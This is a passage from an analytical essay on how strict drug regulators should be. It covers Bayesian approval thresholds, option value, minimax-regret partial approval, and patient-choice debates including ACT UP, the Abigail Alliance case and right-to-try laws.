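The same approach can determine how convincing a trial has to be. A trial usually counts as a success only if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing so well. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that trial designers borrowed this kind of threshold from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Mistakenly rejecting a good batch of products does much less damage than rejecting a good cancer drug.

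They calculate a different threshold for each disease using Bayesian decision analysis, which weighs each possible error by its probability and the harm it would do. They assume that a new drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and they give each possibility a prior, or pre-trial probability, of 50%.

They then put a cost on each error, on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. The cost of a false approval, *c*₁, is 0.07 per patient, which they derive from American data on the harm done by medical treatment in general. The cost of a false rejection, *c*₂, is the severity of the disease that the patient is left with:

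*c*₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

Statisticians calculate years lived with disability by giving each condition a weight, such as 0.005 for mild anaemia or 0.519 for terminal cancer without medication. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. Montazerhodjat and Lo multiply the harm from each kind of error by the number of patients, because a mistaken decision affects all of them. They also include the harm from the trial itself, because some participants may take a useless drug with side effects, and each additional participant delays a good drug for everyone else.

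Once the results are in, the regulator should pick the decision with the lower expected cost. If *q* is the probability that the drug works in the light of the trial, rejecting it has an expected cost of *qc*₂ per patient, and approving it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*c*₁. Approval is the better choice when

*q* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

For pancreatic cancer, the threshold is 0.07/0.78, so the regulator should approve a drug that is more than about 9% likely to work. For prostate cancer, it is 0.07/0.12, or about 58%.

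To turn this into a pass mark for a trial, Montazerhodjat and Lo use a standardised score of how much better patients did on the drug. A useless drug scores 0 on average. A drug that works scores *d* on average, and *d* rises as the trial gets larger. The pass mark with the lowest expected cost is

*d*/2 − ln(*K*)/*d*, where *K* = (*p*₁ × *c*₂) / (*p*₀ × *c*₁).

Here *p*₁ is the prior probability that the drug works and *p*₀ the prior probability that it doesn't. If the two errors are equally harmful and the priors are equal, *K* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pass mark is halfway between the two average scores. A more severe disease makes *K* larger and the pass mark lower. For pancreatic cancer, *K* is about 10 and *d* about 2.8, which gives a pass mark of about 0.6 instead of the usual 1.96. A useless drug would score above 0.6 by chance about 28% of the time.

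Montazerhodjat and Lo chose the trial size in the same calculation. They did this for 25 of the leading causes of early death in the United States, including the following.

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
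| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The best threshold was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases, so on these figures the FDA is usually too strict. It is too lenient for the other five, including diabetes and prostate cancer. The method also tends to call for larger trials. A conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works would need 1,345 patients in each half, compared with the 2,387 recommended for diabetes. The larger trial would miss fewer than 2% of the drugs that work.

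*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), a later version of the study, gives ranges instead of single figures. The best threshold is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, so the main findings hardly changed.

### How far the answer moves

The threshold for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. The first two results in the table below are Montazerhodjat and Lo's. The others come from putting different numbers into their formulas and letting the trial size adjust.

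| Assumption about new drugs for pancreatic cancer | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 50% of them work | 27.9% |
| 60% work | 51.2% |
| 25% work | about 9% |
| 10% work | about 4% |
| 50% work, but a working drug removes only a tenth of the disease's burden | about 4% |

A useless drug should have a better than even chance of approval if 60% of the drugs work, but only about a 9% chance if 25% work. Montazerhodjat and Lo recognise that starting from 50% is wasteful when regulators know more. They suggest that the FDA is well placed to set better priors because it sees confidential results from the whole industry. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, likewise argue against ignoring prior knowledge, since researchers already know that treatment effects in trials tend to be small.

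Small effects create a more serious difficulty, which the last row of the table illustrates. Montazerhodjat and Lo count the whole burden of the disease as the harm from a false rejection, as though the rejected drug would have cured everyone. But they design their trials to detect a modest benefit, one-eighth of the normal variation between patients. A drug that extends life by a few weeks leaves most of the burden of pancreatic cancer in place. If the drug removed a tenth of that burden, the best threshold would be close to the one regulators already use.

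The estimate of the harm from a false approval is equally rough. It is an average for all medical treatment, so it doesn't reflect how toxic a particular drug is or how little doctors know about its harms. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that early trials could provide a better estimate, but these trials are too small to reveal rare harms.

So it would be a mistake to adopt 27.9% as a rule, but the calculation is a good reason to accept weaker evidence when the disease is worse and the existing treatments are poor. It also means that anyone who prefers 2.5% should say what they are assuming. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that a conventional trial with that threshold would be ideal for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients, unlike any of the 25 diseases they studied.

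### Tabarrok's invisible graveyard

The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks Montazerhodjat and Lo's method still understates the harm done by caution. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article for the free-market foundation FEE, he writes that people who die for want of a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard". He welcomes the attempt to count these deaths but believes it leaves some out.

Calculations about the drugs that reach a trial treat the supply of new drugs as fixed. But larger trials cost more, and if testing is expensive, companies will develop fewer drugs. The calculations leave out the patients whom those undeveloped drugs would have saved.

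The analysis also leaves out what happens after the regulator decides. Doctors and researchers keep learning about an approved drug, and the FDA can add warnings or withdraw it. Tabarrok argues that this corrects false approvals, whereas a rejected drug usually disappears and nobody finds out that it would have worked. Averages also leave out differences between patients. A disease that is mild for most people may disable a few, who would benefit from a less strict approval standard than the one that suits the average patient.

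These are real omissions, but they don't all shift the best threshold in the same direction. Easier approval makes it more profitable to develop good drugs, but also to put useless ones through trials and hope for a lucky result. If more trials of useless drugs lowered the share of tested pancreatic cancer drugs that work from 50% to 25%, the best threshold would drop from 27.9% to about 9%.

Corrections can also be slow, as they were with the diet drug sibutramine. A drug that does nothing and causes no striking harm may never attract enough attention for anyone to withdraw it. But some false rejections get corrected too, because a company can run another trial or sell the drug abroad and return with better evidence. Tabarrok is probably right that this happens less often, since a company has to believe the drug is worth the expense.

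Tabarrok would like the FDA to act more like a consumer magazine, publishing its findings on drugs without banning any. Patients and their doctors would then decide how much risk to accept, whereas a regulator that counted deaths from both kinds of error equally would still make that decision for them.

### Randall against the risk-neutral regulator

A regulator that counts both errors equally is risk-neutral. It considers only the average result and ignores how widely the possible results vary. Randall replies that few people other than economists want this. The public supports the FDA's demand for safe and effective drugs, and is indignant when an approved drug harms more people than expected.

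Randall begins with a well-known argument about public investment by the American economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind. They reasoned that a government can ignore the risk of any one project because each citizen has only a tiny stake in it. Randall points out that this doesn't apply to medicine, where one patient suffers the whole of a side effect. He is right, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser don't need Arrow and Lind's argument, because they claim only that each patient should want the best chance of surviving.

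Randall then considers what people would choose if they didn't know how healthy they were going to be, a test of fairness associated with the philosopher John Rawls. They might agree to maximise the average number of healthy years. But they might instead want to maximise the median, to do the best for the typical person, or give priority to those with the worst prospects.

Neither judging a drug by its median outcome nor giving priority to the worst off clearly favours stricter regulation. If a drug gave 99% of its users an extra month of life and killed the other 1%, the median outcome would improve, so a median rule would give less weight to rare deaths than equal counting does. Giving priority to the worst off would favour easier approval of drugs for severe diseases, which Bayesian decision analysis also supports.

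Randall also worries that a risk-neutral regulator would approve treatments that are barely better than nothing, leaving patients little reason to put up with the cost and trouble of taking them. He concludes that a treatment should offer substantially better prospects than leaving the disease alone.

Economists could answer that the calculation should include cost and trouble, which would rule out some of these treatments. Viscusi and Zeckhauser left costs out only for simplicity. A harder problem is that if approval no longer meant a drug was clearly worth taking, people might also stop taking drugs that would save their lives. A regulator who wanted to minimise deaths would have to count the resulting deaths too, and nobody has a good estimate of them.

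Most people's dislike of risk doesn't justify extra caution, though some people argue that it does. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued against this view decades ago with a choice between two chemicals. Chemical A causes cancer in 1 person in 10,000 each year. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 person in 1,000, which averages to 1 in 20,000. A person exposed to B is half as likely to get cancer, even though A may feel safer because its risk is known. Disliking risk is no reason to choose A, because the person either gets cancer or doesn't with both chemicals, and B makes cancer less likely.

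This reply is convincing when the outcomes are the same, but weaker when treatments lead to lives of different lengths. A patient could sensibly prefer a certain five years to an even chance of one year or ten, although the gamble averages five and a half. A regulator who maximised average years of life would overrule that patient.

Randall may well be right about public opinion. He adds that patients whose prospects are truly grim are more likely to accept counting both kinds of error equally. But public demand for caution doesn't show that caution saves lives, and patients who want it may not realise how many deaths it causes. Randall is also less opposed to change than his criticism suggests, since he approves of regulators' general move toward faster reviews and easier access to trials for people with devastating illnesses.

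### The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials

The FDA has accepted part of this method. In January 2026 it announced draft guidance on using Bayesian statistics in pivotal trials (*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, 2026). It invited comments until 13 March and said the guidance would not bind the agency or anyone else.

The draft deals mainly with priors, which a company could use to combine a new trial's results with what researchers already knew, for instance from earlier trials or other groups of patients. In a short summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the FDA asks companies to choose the prior in advance, justify it and show how much it affects the result. They should also define success before the trial starts and estimate, usually by simulation, how often the design would lead to the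 right conclusion. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026), a biostatistician's reading of the draft, stresses that the FDA is asking for this justification as well as giving permission.

Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026), in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, report that the FDA still insists on the usual limit on false approvals when the prior contains no real information. They agree with the FDA, because a Bayesian analysis with such a prior works much like a conventional one. But when researchers already have good evidence that a drug works, designing the trial around the assumption that it does nothing makes less sense.

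In its summary *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes three ways a company can set the standard of success for a Bayesian trial. The company can match the conventional 2.5% limit on false positives, require a certain probability that the drug works, or weigh the drug's benefits against its risks. The third comes closest to what Montazerhodjat and Lo propose. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation, reports that the industry group BIO asked the FDA to explain when it will expect a Bayesian trial to meet the conventional limit.

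In a comment that Gelman and his co-authors discuss, Scott Evans and three colleagues warn that trials could become less objective if a company or its researchers choose the prior. The company has an interest in an optimistic prior, and in the pancreatic cancer example, raising the prior from 50% to 60% can nearly double the best threshold. Gelman and his co-authors answer that companies already choose much of a trial's design, and that a prior is acceptable if reviewers can see it, question it and compare the result with an analysis that leaves it out.

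The agency's notice and summary explain how to choose and defend a prior, but they assign no weight to either error and set no separate thresholds for mild and deadly diseases. A company that wanted to run a pancreatic cancer trial with a 27.9% threshold would still have to persuade the FDA that a false rejection is ten times as harmful as a false approval.

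## The case for trying the uncertain option and learning from it

A regulator that counts both errors equally is indifferent between a treatment known to harm 1 patient in 100 and one whose risk is uncertain but averages 1 in 100. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that the uncertain treatment is the better choice if patients can change their minds later. It has option value because patients can keep taking it if it turns out well and go back to the old one if it doesn't.

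### A patient with two decisions

Suppose a patient with a long-term illness picks a treatment this year and again next year, and is either healthy or sick in each year. The established treatment has a 50% chance of keeping the patient healthy each year, so using it both years gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 healthy year on average.

The new treatment is also expected to work half the time, but its true success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every figure equally likely. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(1, 1), where the two numbers act like counts of past successes and failures. The expected chance of success is the first number divided by the total, and each new result adds 1 to the matching count. If the first result is a success, the belief becomes Beta(2, 1) and the chance of another success rises to 2/3. If it is a failure, the belief becomes Beta(1, 2) and the chance of success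 falls to 1/3.

A patient who starts on the new treatment should therefore stay on it after a success, and after a failure should switch to the established one, which still works half the time. The expected number of healthy periods is

0.5 × (1 + 2/3) + 0.5 × (0 + 1/2) ≈ 1.083.

Trying the uncertain treatment first and learning from the result yields an average of 1.083 healthy periods out of two, compared with 1 on the established treatment. (Viscusi and Zeckhauser print 1.085 because they round 2/3 to 0.67.) The two treatments offer the same odds in the first period, so the whole gain comes in the second, when the patient's chance of being healthy is 58% instead of 50%. The gain grows with more periods. Over three, the same approach yields an average of 1.67 healthy periods, compared with 1.5 on the established treatment.

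The table shows what happens under two other beliefs about the new treatment.

| Belief about the new treatment | Chance of success at first | Chance after one success | Healthy periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): any success rate is equally likely | 50% | 66.7% | 1.083 |
| Beta(100, 100): like having seen 200 cases, half of them successes | 50% | 50.2% | 1.001 |
| Beta(1, 1.2): uncertain and slightly worse on average | 45.5% | 62.5% | 1.011 |

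With 200 earlier cases behind it, the new treatment has almost no advantage, because one more result barely changes anyone's opinion of it. In the last row, the patient accepts a lower chance of health in the first period, 45% instead of 50%, and still does slightly better overall because the chance in the second period rises to 56%. But 45% is close to the lower limit. With a belief of the form Beta(1, *b*), the patient should start on the established treatment if the new one's initial chance of success is below about 44.7%.

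### When the argument fails

If the patient had to stick with the first choice for both periods, the new treatment in the top row would give 1 healthy period, no more than the established one. The same is true if the patient can switch but learns the first period's result only after the second decision. In either case, the treatment in the bottom row would give 0.91, so trying it would be a mistake.

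Harm that can't be undone is worse. Suppose a failure on the new treatment left the patient permanently sick, while a failure on the established one cost only that period. Starting on the new treatment would then yield

0.5 × (1 + 2/3) + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.83.

Randall illustrates the danger with an image from the researchers Naevdal and Oppenheimer. A blindfolded person walks toward a cliff and earns money for each step. Each safe step shows that the edge is further ahead, but if the fall is bad enough, the person shouldn't take any steps.

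By the time a woman could find out that thalidomide had harmed her child, the damage was permanent and she had no decision left to revise, so trying the drug had no option value for that pregnancy. By contrast, a patient whose new sleeping pill merely fails to work has one bad night and can then stop taking it.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser extend their argument to treatments that can kill, but there the uncertain treatment is better for a different reason. In their example, a patient who survives two rounds of treatment is certain to live for a third period. The established treatment offers a 50% chance of surviving each round, which gives an expected 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 period of life. The uncertain treatment also offers a 50% chance of surviving the first round, but a patient who survives it has a 2/3 chance of surviving the second, which gives an expected 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.33, or about 1.17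 periods.

This patient gains because successes on an uncertain treatment tend to come together, which helps anyone who needs several in a row. The gain isn't option value, since the patient never switches. The same clustering hurts a patient who needs only one success in two attempts. If such patients couldn't switch after a failure, the established treatment would cure 75% of them and the uncertain one only 67%.

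### Learning for other patients

Patients can learn from their own experience only when a treatment's effects are fairly common and show up quickly. A patient who survives one scan with New Drug, the less familiar of the two contrast agents, learns almost nothing about whether it kills 1 person in 50,000. Evidence from many patients is far more useful. If there is initially a one-in-three chance that New Drug is that dangerous and a two-in-three chance that it is harmless, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2% after 150,000 scans without a death. This assumes doctors would recognise and report any death the drug caused.

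To show how much future patients could gain, Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine a drug whose side effect has an expected risk of 1%, though further evidence might put the figure at 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1%. If regulators would withdraw the drug at 5% or more, it has a 10% chance of being withdrawn. In the remaining cases, the average risk is about 0.28%. Patients at first face the same risk as they would with a drug firmly established to have a 1% risk, but later patients face a much lower risk if the drug stays on sale.

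The manufacturer would prefer the firmly established 1%, because it could count on keeping the drug on the market. So would an official who feared being blamed for approving a drug and then having to withdraw it.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser conclude that if regulators almost never withdraw a drug, they are approving too few. This would follow if regulators reliably found harms and acted on them, but a low number of withdrawals can also mean that nobody is looking for harms. Viscusi and Zeckhauser concede that agencies are slow to admit mistakes and that patients already taking a drug may want to keep taking it. Follow-up studies are also sometimes late or missing, which makes the option to reverse an approval less valuable.

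A harder problem is that the people who take the early risk may not be the ones who benefit. In another of their examples, patients A and B have the same disease. The established drug is worth 70 to each of them on a scale that combines safety and effectiveness. The new drug is equally likely to be worth 58 or 80 to both, and one patient's experience will show which. If A tries it first, A's expected value is 69. B can then choose the better drug, for an expected value of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75. Their average is 72, compared with 70 if both took the established drug, but A gives up one expected point for B's benefit.

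If they tossed a coin to decide who went first, each would expect 72 before the toss, and both should agree to it. But real patients don't decide their order this way, and medical ethics requires doctors to give each patient the treatment that is best for that patient. Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept that early users must expect to benefit themselves, however much others might learn, so their argument doesn't justify giving A the new drug. The argument is strongest for a patient who has no good alternative or who will make the same choice many times.

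### Randall on ambiguity and learning

Randall agrees that learning can be valuable but denies that ambiguity is. He compares several games in which a player draws ten balls from an urn, putting each one back, and wins $10 for every yellow ball. In the simplest game, half the balls are yellow and the player wins $50 on average. In another, the player picks an urn at random from a collection in which the proportion of yellow balls varies but averages one half. The average winnings are still $50, and they rise only if the player can abandon a disappointing urn after two draws.

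The value of being able to switch depends on how widely the urns vary. If every proportion of yellow balls is equally likely, the right to switch to an ordinary half-yellow urn raises the expected winnings to about $56.67. If each urn holds 50 balls taken at random from a half-yellow supply, most urns are close to half yellow, so the right to switch is worth only about 40 cents.

Players who dislike ambiguity, as most people do when faced with Ellsberg's urn, would pay more to switch to an urn with known odds than to another uncertain one. Randall concludes that nobody except perhaps a desperate patient wants ambiguity for its own sake. The disagreement is partly about words, since a fully understood treatment would leave nothing to learn. But Randall's wording is more accurate, because uncertainty should count in a treatment's favor only if someone can resolve it in time to use the answer.

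He then asks where the uncertainty comes from. If some treatments are better than others for everyone, what one patient learns is useful to all patients. Organised testing before release should then find bad treatments more efficiently than leaving patients to experiment on themselves. In that case, the chance to learn is a reason to run good trials but not a reason for regulators to relax their standards.

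But people also respond differently to the same drug. Suppose a drug always works for half of patients and never works for the rest, and nobody can tell in advance who is who. A patient who tries it for one period, and switches to the ordinary 50% treatment if it fails, can expect

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.25 healthy periods.

That is a bigger gain than in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's example, even though the drug could be decades old and its 50% success rate firmly established. Randall thinks differences between patients account for most of the benefit of trying and switching. Those differences are a good reason to have several approved treatments for a recurring illness that seldom kills, such as migraine, but they don't show that regulators should approve riskier ones.

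Randall's preference for testing before release works less well for rare harms, which ordinary trials can easily miss. Viscusi and Zeckhauser say waiting would be worthwhile if tests could resolve the uncertainty in a day or a month. But often the only practical way to measure a rare risk is to let many people use the drug and monitor them.

### Manski's minimax-regret rule

Regulators usually keep a new drug from almost everyone during trials and then, if they approve it, let doctors prescribe it freely. The economist Charles Manski suggests giving each treatment to some patients while researchers collect evidence. In *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (2007), he bases the split on regret, the gap between a planner's result and the best result possible with full knowledge. Under the minimax-regret rule, the planner picks the option whose largest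 possible regret is smallest.

Manski's simplest example is an imaginary disease, x-pox, with two possible treatments. One saves everybody who takes it and the other saves nobody, but the planner doesn't know which is which. If everyone gets the same treatment, the whole population might die. Giving each treatment to half the people guarantees that half survive, although each person's chance is no better than if the planner had guessed one treatment for everyone. Doctors would then know how to save anyone who caught x-pox later.

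In a more realistic case, suppose the established treatment gives an average result of *A*, and the new one could average anything from *L* to *U*. If a share *d* of patients get the new treatment and it turns out as badly as possible, the regret per patient is *d*(*A* − *L*). If it turns out as well as possible, the regret is (1 − *d*)(*U* − *A*), because too few patients got it. The larger of these is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when

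*d* = (*U* − *A*) / (*U* − *L*).

Manski applies this to a deadly disease, measuring how many of the next five years patients survive. The established treatment gives an average of 3.5 years. Nobody knows how the new one affects survival, so its average could be anywhere from 0 to 5 years. The rule assigns the new treatment to (5 − 3.5)/5 = 30% of patients. The largest possible regret is then 1.05 years per patient, compared with 1.5 if everyone got the established treatment and 3.5 if everyone got the new one.

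Each year a new group of patients needs treatment, and the planner uses the results from earlier groups to recalculate the share assigned to each treatment. In Manski's example, 10% of patients on the new treatment die in the first year and 2% in each later year.

| Years of evidence | Possible average survival on the new treatment | Share of new patients who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 years | 30% |
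| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% |

The second row shows a weakness in the rule. In the first year, 20% of patients on the established treatment die, twice the rate on the new one, yet the share of patients given the new treatment falls from 30% to 28%. This happens because the rule is based only on which outcomes are possible, and everyone on the new treatment could still die in the second year. Someone who considered how likely that was would probably give more patients the new treatment at that point, perhaps all of them.

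Manski prefers his rule when planners have no good basis for saying how likely each result is, and he considers it more objective than a Bayesian prior. But someone still has to choose *L* and *U*. If experts decided that the new treatment couldn't average less than 2.5 years, the share of patients who initially get it would double to 60%.

He also admits that applying the rule to each year's patients separately may not minimise regret over the whole period. But he considers it an advantage that the rule doesn't require one year's patients to make sacrifices for later ones. In the example of A and B, by contrast, the first patient loses out.

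*Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) compares this approach to an investor spreading money over several assets. The comparison is imperfect because the investor owns the whole portfolio, while each patient gets one treatment and has to live with the result. Random assignment at least gives everyone the same chance of getting the better treatment.

### Partial approval

To follow the rule exactly, a country would have to assign all its patients to treatments at random, which Manski thinks Americans would not accept. He proposes partial approval as a compromise. During a phase 3 trial, the FDA would grant the company a temporary licence to sell a limited quantity of the drug. The company would report its results regularly, perhaps once a year, and the agency would raise or lower the limit. At the end of the trial, the FDA would either lift the limit or ban further sales.

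In return, companies would have to run longer trials. Many current trials measure surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol or blood pressure, because waiting for heart attacks and deaths takes too long. A drug can improve a surrogate without helping patients live longer, and enrolling more people doesn't solve that problem. Longer trials delay access for patients and sales for companies, so both resist them. Allowing limited sales during the trials might make the wait acceptable. Manski (2009), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, argues that the longer studies could limit problems like those caused by Vioxx.

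The proposal is for drugs that nobody can yet classify as beneficial or harmful. The blog Healthcare Economist overlooks this when it objects that limiting the sale of a beneficial drug is hard to justify and that there is no reason to sell a potentially harmful one at all. Its stronger objections are that insurers might refuse to pay until full approval and that longer trials would make drugs more expensive to develop.

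The limit would also create a problem of fairness. Manski expects the company to charge whatever price earns it the most from its quota, so a scarce drug might go to the patients who could pay for it. These patients would not be a random sample, so their results would be harder to interpret than the trial's. Some patients might also refuse to join a trial that could assign them to the old treatment if they could buy the new one. In slides with the same title as the 2009 article, Manski leaves open how to run the licences and how they would affect the development of new drugs.

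In *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025) model a regulator that can let a company sell a drug to part of the market before the final trial. The company knows how much the trial will cost, but the regulator doesn't. If the cost might be high enough to make the company give up, early sales can make the trial worth running. The best policy can therefore include partial approval even for a drug with low expected effectiveness. The regulator accepts a likely loss on the early sales to find out whether the drug works.

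The FDA already approves some drugs on preliminary evidence and requires a confirmatory trial afterwards. Xu and colleagues count seven such approvals in 2024, six of them for rare diseases. They recommend that lawmakers also let regulators offer early access only to particular groups of patients, which would be easier to enforce than a limit on the number of packets sold.

A large trial can achieve much of what Manski wants without any sales. The British RECOVERY trial randomly assigned hospital patients with COVID-19 to treatments, and tested 14 in adults in its first two years, according to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. The trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths and that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not. Its monitoring committee often discussed how long to keep testing a treatment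 when early results were slightly unfavourable. Stopping early would spare some patients a useless drug, but weak evidence might not persuade doctors elsewhere to stop using it.

For some rare and deadly diseases, there are too few patients for such a trial. *In silico study of medical decision-making for rare diseases* used a computer to simulate patients choosing between two untested treatments, and found that patients did better overall when they decided in different ways. If everyone reasoned alike, they might all settle on the same treatment and learn nothing about the other.

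### People who neglect chances to learn

Many people pass up a chance to learn even when they would lose nothing by taking it. Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Shunning uncertainty*, asked Dutch students to bet on the colour of a poker chip drawn from one of two bags. One bag held five red chips and five black, and the other held ten chips that the student had picked blindfolded from a box with equal numbers of each colour. A correct guess won €10. The bags were equally good for a single bet, and 23% of students chose the uncertain bag when they made only one.

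Other students had to bet twice on the same bag, with the chip put back in between, and could change colours after the first draw. This made the uncertain bag better. If the first chip was red, the chance that the second would be red rose to 54.5%, so a student who bet on the colour just drawn could expect €10.45 from the two bets, against €10 from the known bag. For some students the bags held only four chips, so they could learn more from one draw, and the expected winnings rose to €11.20. Only 34% of the students who bet twice chose the uncertain bag, and the four-chip version was no more popular than the ten-chip one.

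A gain of 45 cents is small, and a student who disliked ambiguity might reasonably have given it up. But almost 40% of those who chose the uncertain bag didn't use what they learned, and placed their second bet against the colour they had just seen. If that many people bet the wrong way, the average gain from the ten-chip bag falls from 45 cents to about 10.

In another experiment, 47 students had to draw a chip from each bag before choosing a bag for a single bet. Most correctly guessed that the uncertain bag held more chips of the colour they had drawn, but only 36% of all the students chose to bet on it. Some explained that the known bag certainly held five red chips, whereas they had seen only one in the other.

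Students did better when a single draw removed all the uncertainty. In the last experiment, the uncertain bag held either two red marbles or two black ones, so anyone who had drawn from it once was sure to win the second bet. Of 32 students, 75% chose the uncertain bag. Most of them did not apply the lesson when they moved on to the four-chip task, where one draw gave only partial information and only 31% chose the uncertain bag.

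The participants were small groups of students playing for small prizes, and patients may think harder about what they could learn from trying a treatment. But most medical evidence resembles the four-chip bag more than the two-marble one. For example, a patient who feels better after a month on a new drug might have recovered without it.

Doctors may also fail to act on what they see. Trautmann and Zeckhauser cite an earlier study in which primary care doctors treating depression tended not to adjust the drug or the dose in response to changes in patients' symptoms. If a doctor will keep prescribing the first drug however the patient responds, the patient gains nothing from starting with the uncertain one.

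## The case for letting patients set their own risk tolerance

The rules described so far would give everyone with the same disease the same answer. Supporters of patient choice think informed patients should decide for themselves, because how much risk is worth taking depends on how ill they are and what they care about.

### Why one threshold can't suit everyone

Suppose a drug prevents half the deaths from a disease but kills 5% of the people who take it. Patients with advanced disease have an 80% chance of dying without it, so they gain 40 percentage points in their chance of survival and lose 5. Patients at an early stage have a 6% chance of dying, so they gain 3 points and lose 5. If 95% of patients are at the early stage, the average gain is 4.85 points, slightly less than the 5-point loss. A regulator who looked only at the average would reject a drug that could save about a third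 of the sickest patients.

The regulator could account for differences in prognosis by approving the drug only for advanced disease. Differences in values are harder to handle because they don't appear in medical records. A patient who minds being killed by a drug more than dying of the disease may refuse a treatment that another patient with the same prognosis would take. Approving the drug lets both patients act on their values, since nobody has to take it, whereas rejecting it makes the choice for them.

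Jeffrey Singer, a doctor at the libertarian Cato Institute, applies this reasoning to Huntington's disease in the Reason article *Huntington’s patients shouldn’t need the FDA’s permission to take risks* (2026). No approved treatment slows this fatal inherited brain disease. In 2025 the company uniQure reported that an experimental gene therapy had slowed the disease by about 75% over three years. Singer accepts that scientists have legitimate questions about the result, which came from comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones in a database, not with patients randomly assigned to go without treatment. He thinks patients and their doctors should be free to act before those questions are settled. But surgeons deliver the therapy through holes in the skull, and a patient who regrets it can't stop taking it.

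### The AIDS protests of 1988

On 11 October 1988, more than 1,000 people surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to AIDS drugs. (The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts the number at about 1,500.) According to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025), people lived an average of three years after an AIDS diagnosis, while the FDA took ten years to approve a drug. The only approved drug, AZT, delayed death but didn't prevent it. The FDA had refused to release another promising drug because it had caused blindness in some tests, a risk some patients would gladly have accepted for a chance of survival.

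ACT UP, the group behind the protest, wanted the FDA to approve drugs more quickly once they had proved safe and were effective in theory, not to stop checking them. It also wanted researchers to compare new drugs with existing ones instead of placebos. In *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, activists demanded that people with AIDS help to choose which drugs to test and to design the trials.

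Within a week the FDA issued a rule meant to speed up the approval of drugs for life-threatening illnesses. A later programme, Parallel Track, let doctors prescribe experimental AIDS drugs to people outside trials.

### The Abigail Alliance case

Abigail Burroughs had head and neck cancer, and her family tried unsuccessfully to get her an experimental drug called Erbitux. The Abigail Alliance, a patients' group named after her, later sued the FDA, arguing that the Constitution gives terminally ill patients a right to drugs that have passed early safety trials.

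A divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in May 2006, but the full court reversed that decision by 8 votes to 2 in August 2007, as FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007) reported. Griffith (2007) wrote for the majority that no such right was "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". The two dissenting judges thought the majority had described the right too narrowly. According to SCOTUSblog, they thought the case concerned "a right to save one's life".

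The drug Burroughs's family had asked for, Erbitux, turned out to be useful, and the FDA approved it for head and neck cancer in 2006 (Cato Institute, 2007). Most experimental drugs don't turn out to be useful. By the FDA's figures, a drug that has just passed phase 1 has roughly an 8 to 10% chance of getting through phase 3.

### Right-to-try laws

The court had decided only what the Constitution guarantees, so lawmakers could still grant access. Forty-one states passed "right-to-try" laws, and Congress passed a federal one in 2018. The federal law covers patients with a life-threatening disease who have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. They don't need the FDA's permission to take a drug that has passed phase 1, if the company agrees to supply it.

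Few drugs have reached patients under the federal Right to Try law. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from 2018 to 2022, 4 in 2023 and 5 in 2024. The agency doesn't publish the number of patients. President Trump has said that the law saved thousands of lives, but *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026), an article by FactCheck.org, found nothing to support this. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist, told the site there had been only "a handful of reported cases".

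One reason is that patients already had another route, the FDA's expanded access programme, under which a doctor can ask the agency to let a patient take an unapproved drug. From 2019 to 2023 the FDA granted all but 158 of 17,964 requests for single patients. These figures don't include patients whose doctors never applied, often because the company had already said no. Neither route obliges a company to supply its drug, and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, says companies refuse far more often than the agency does.

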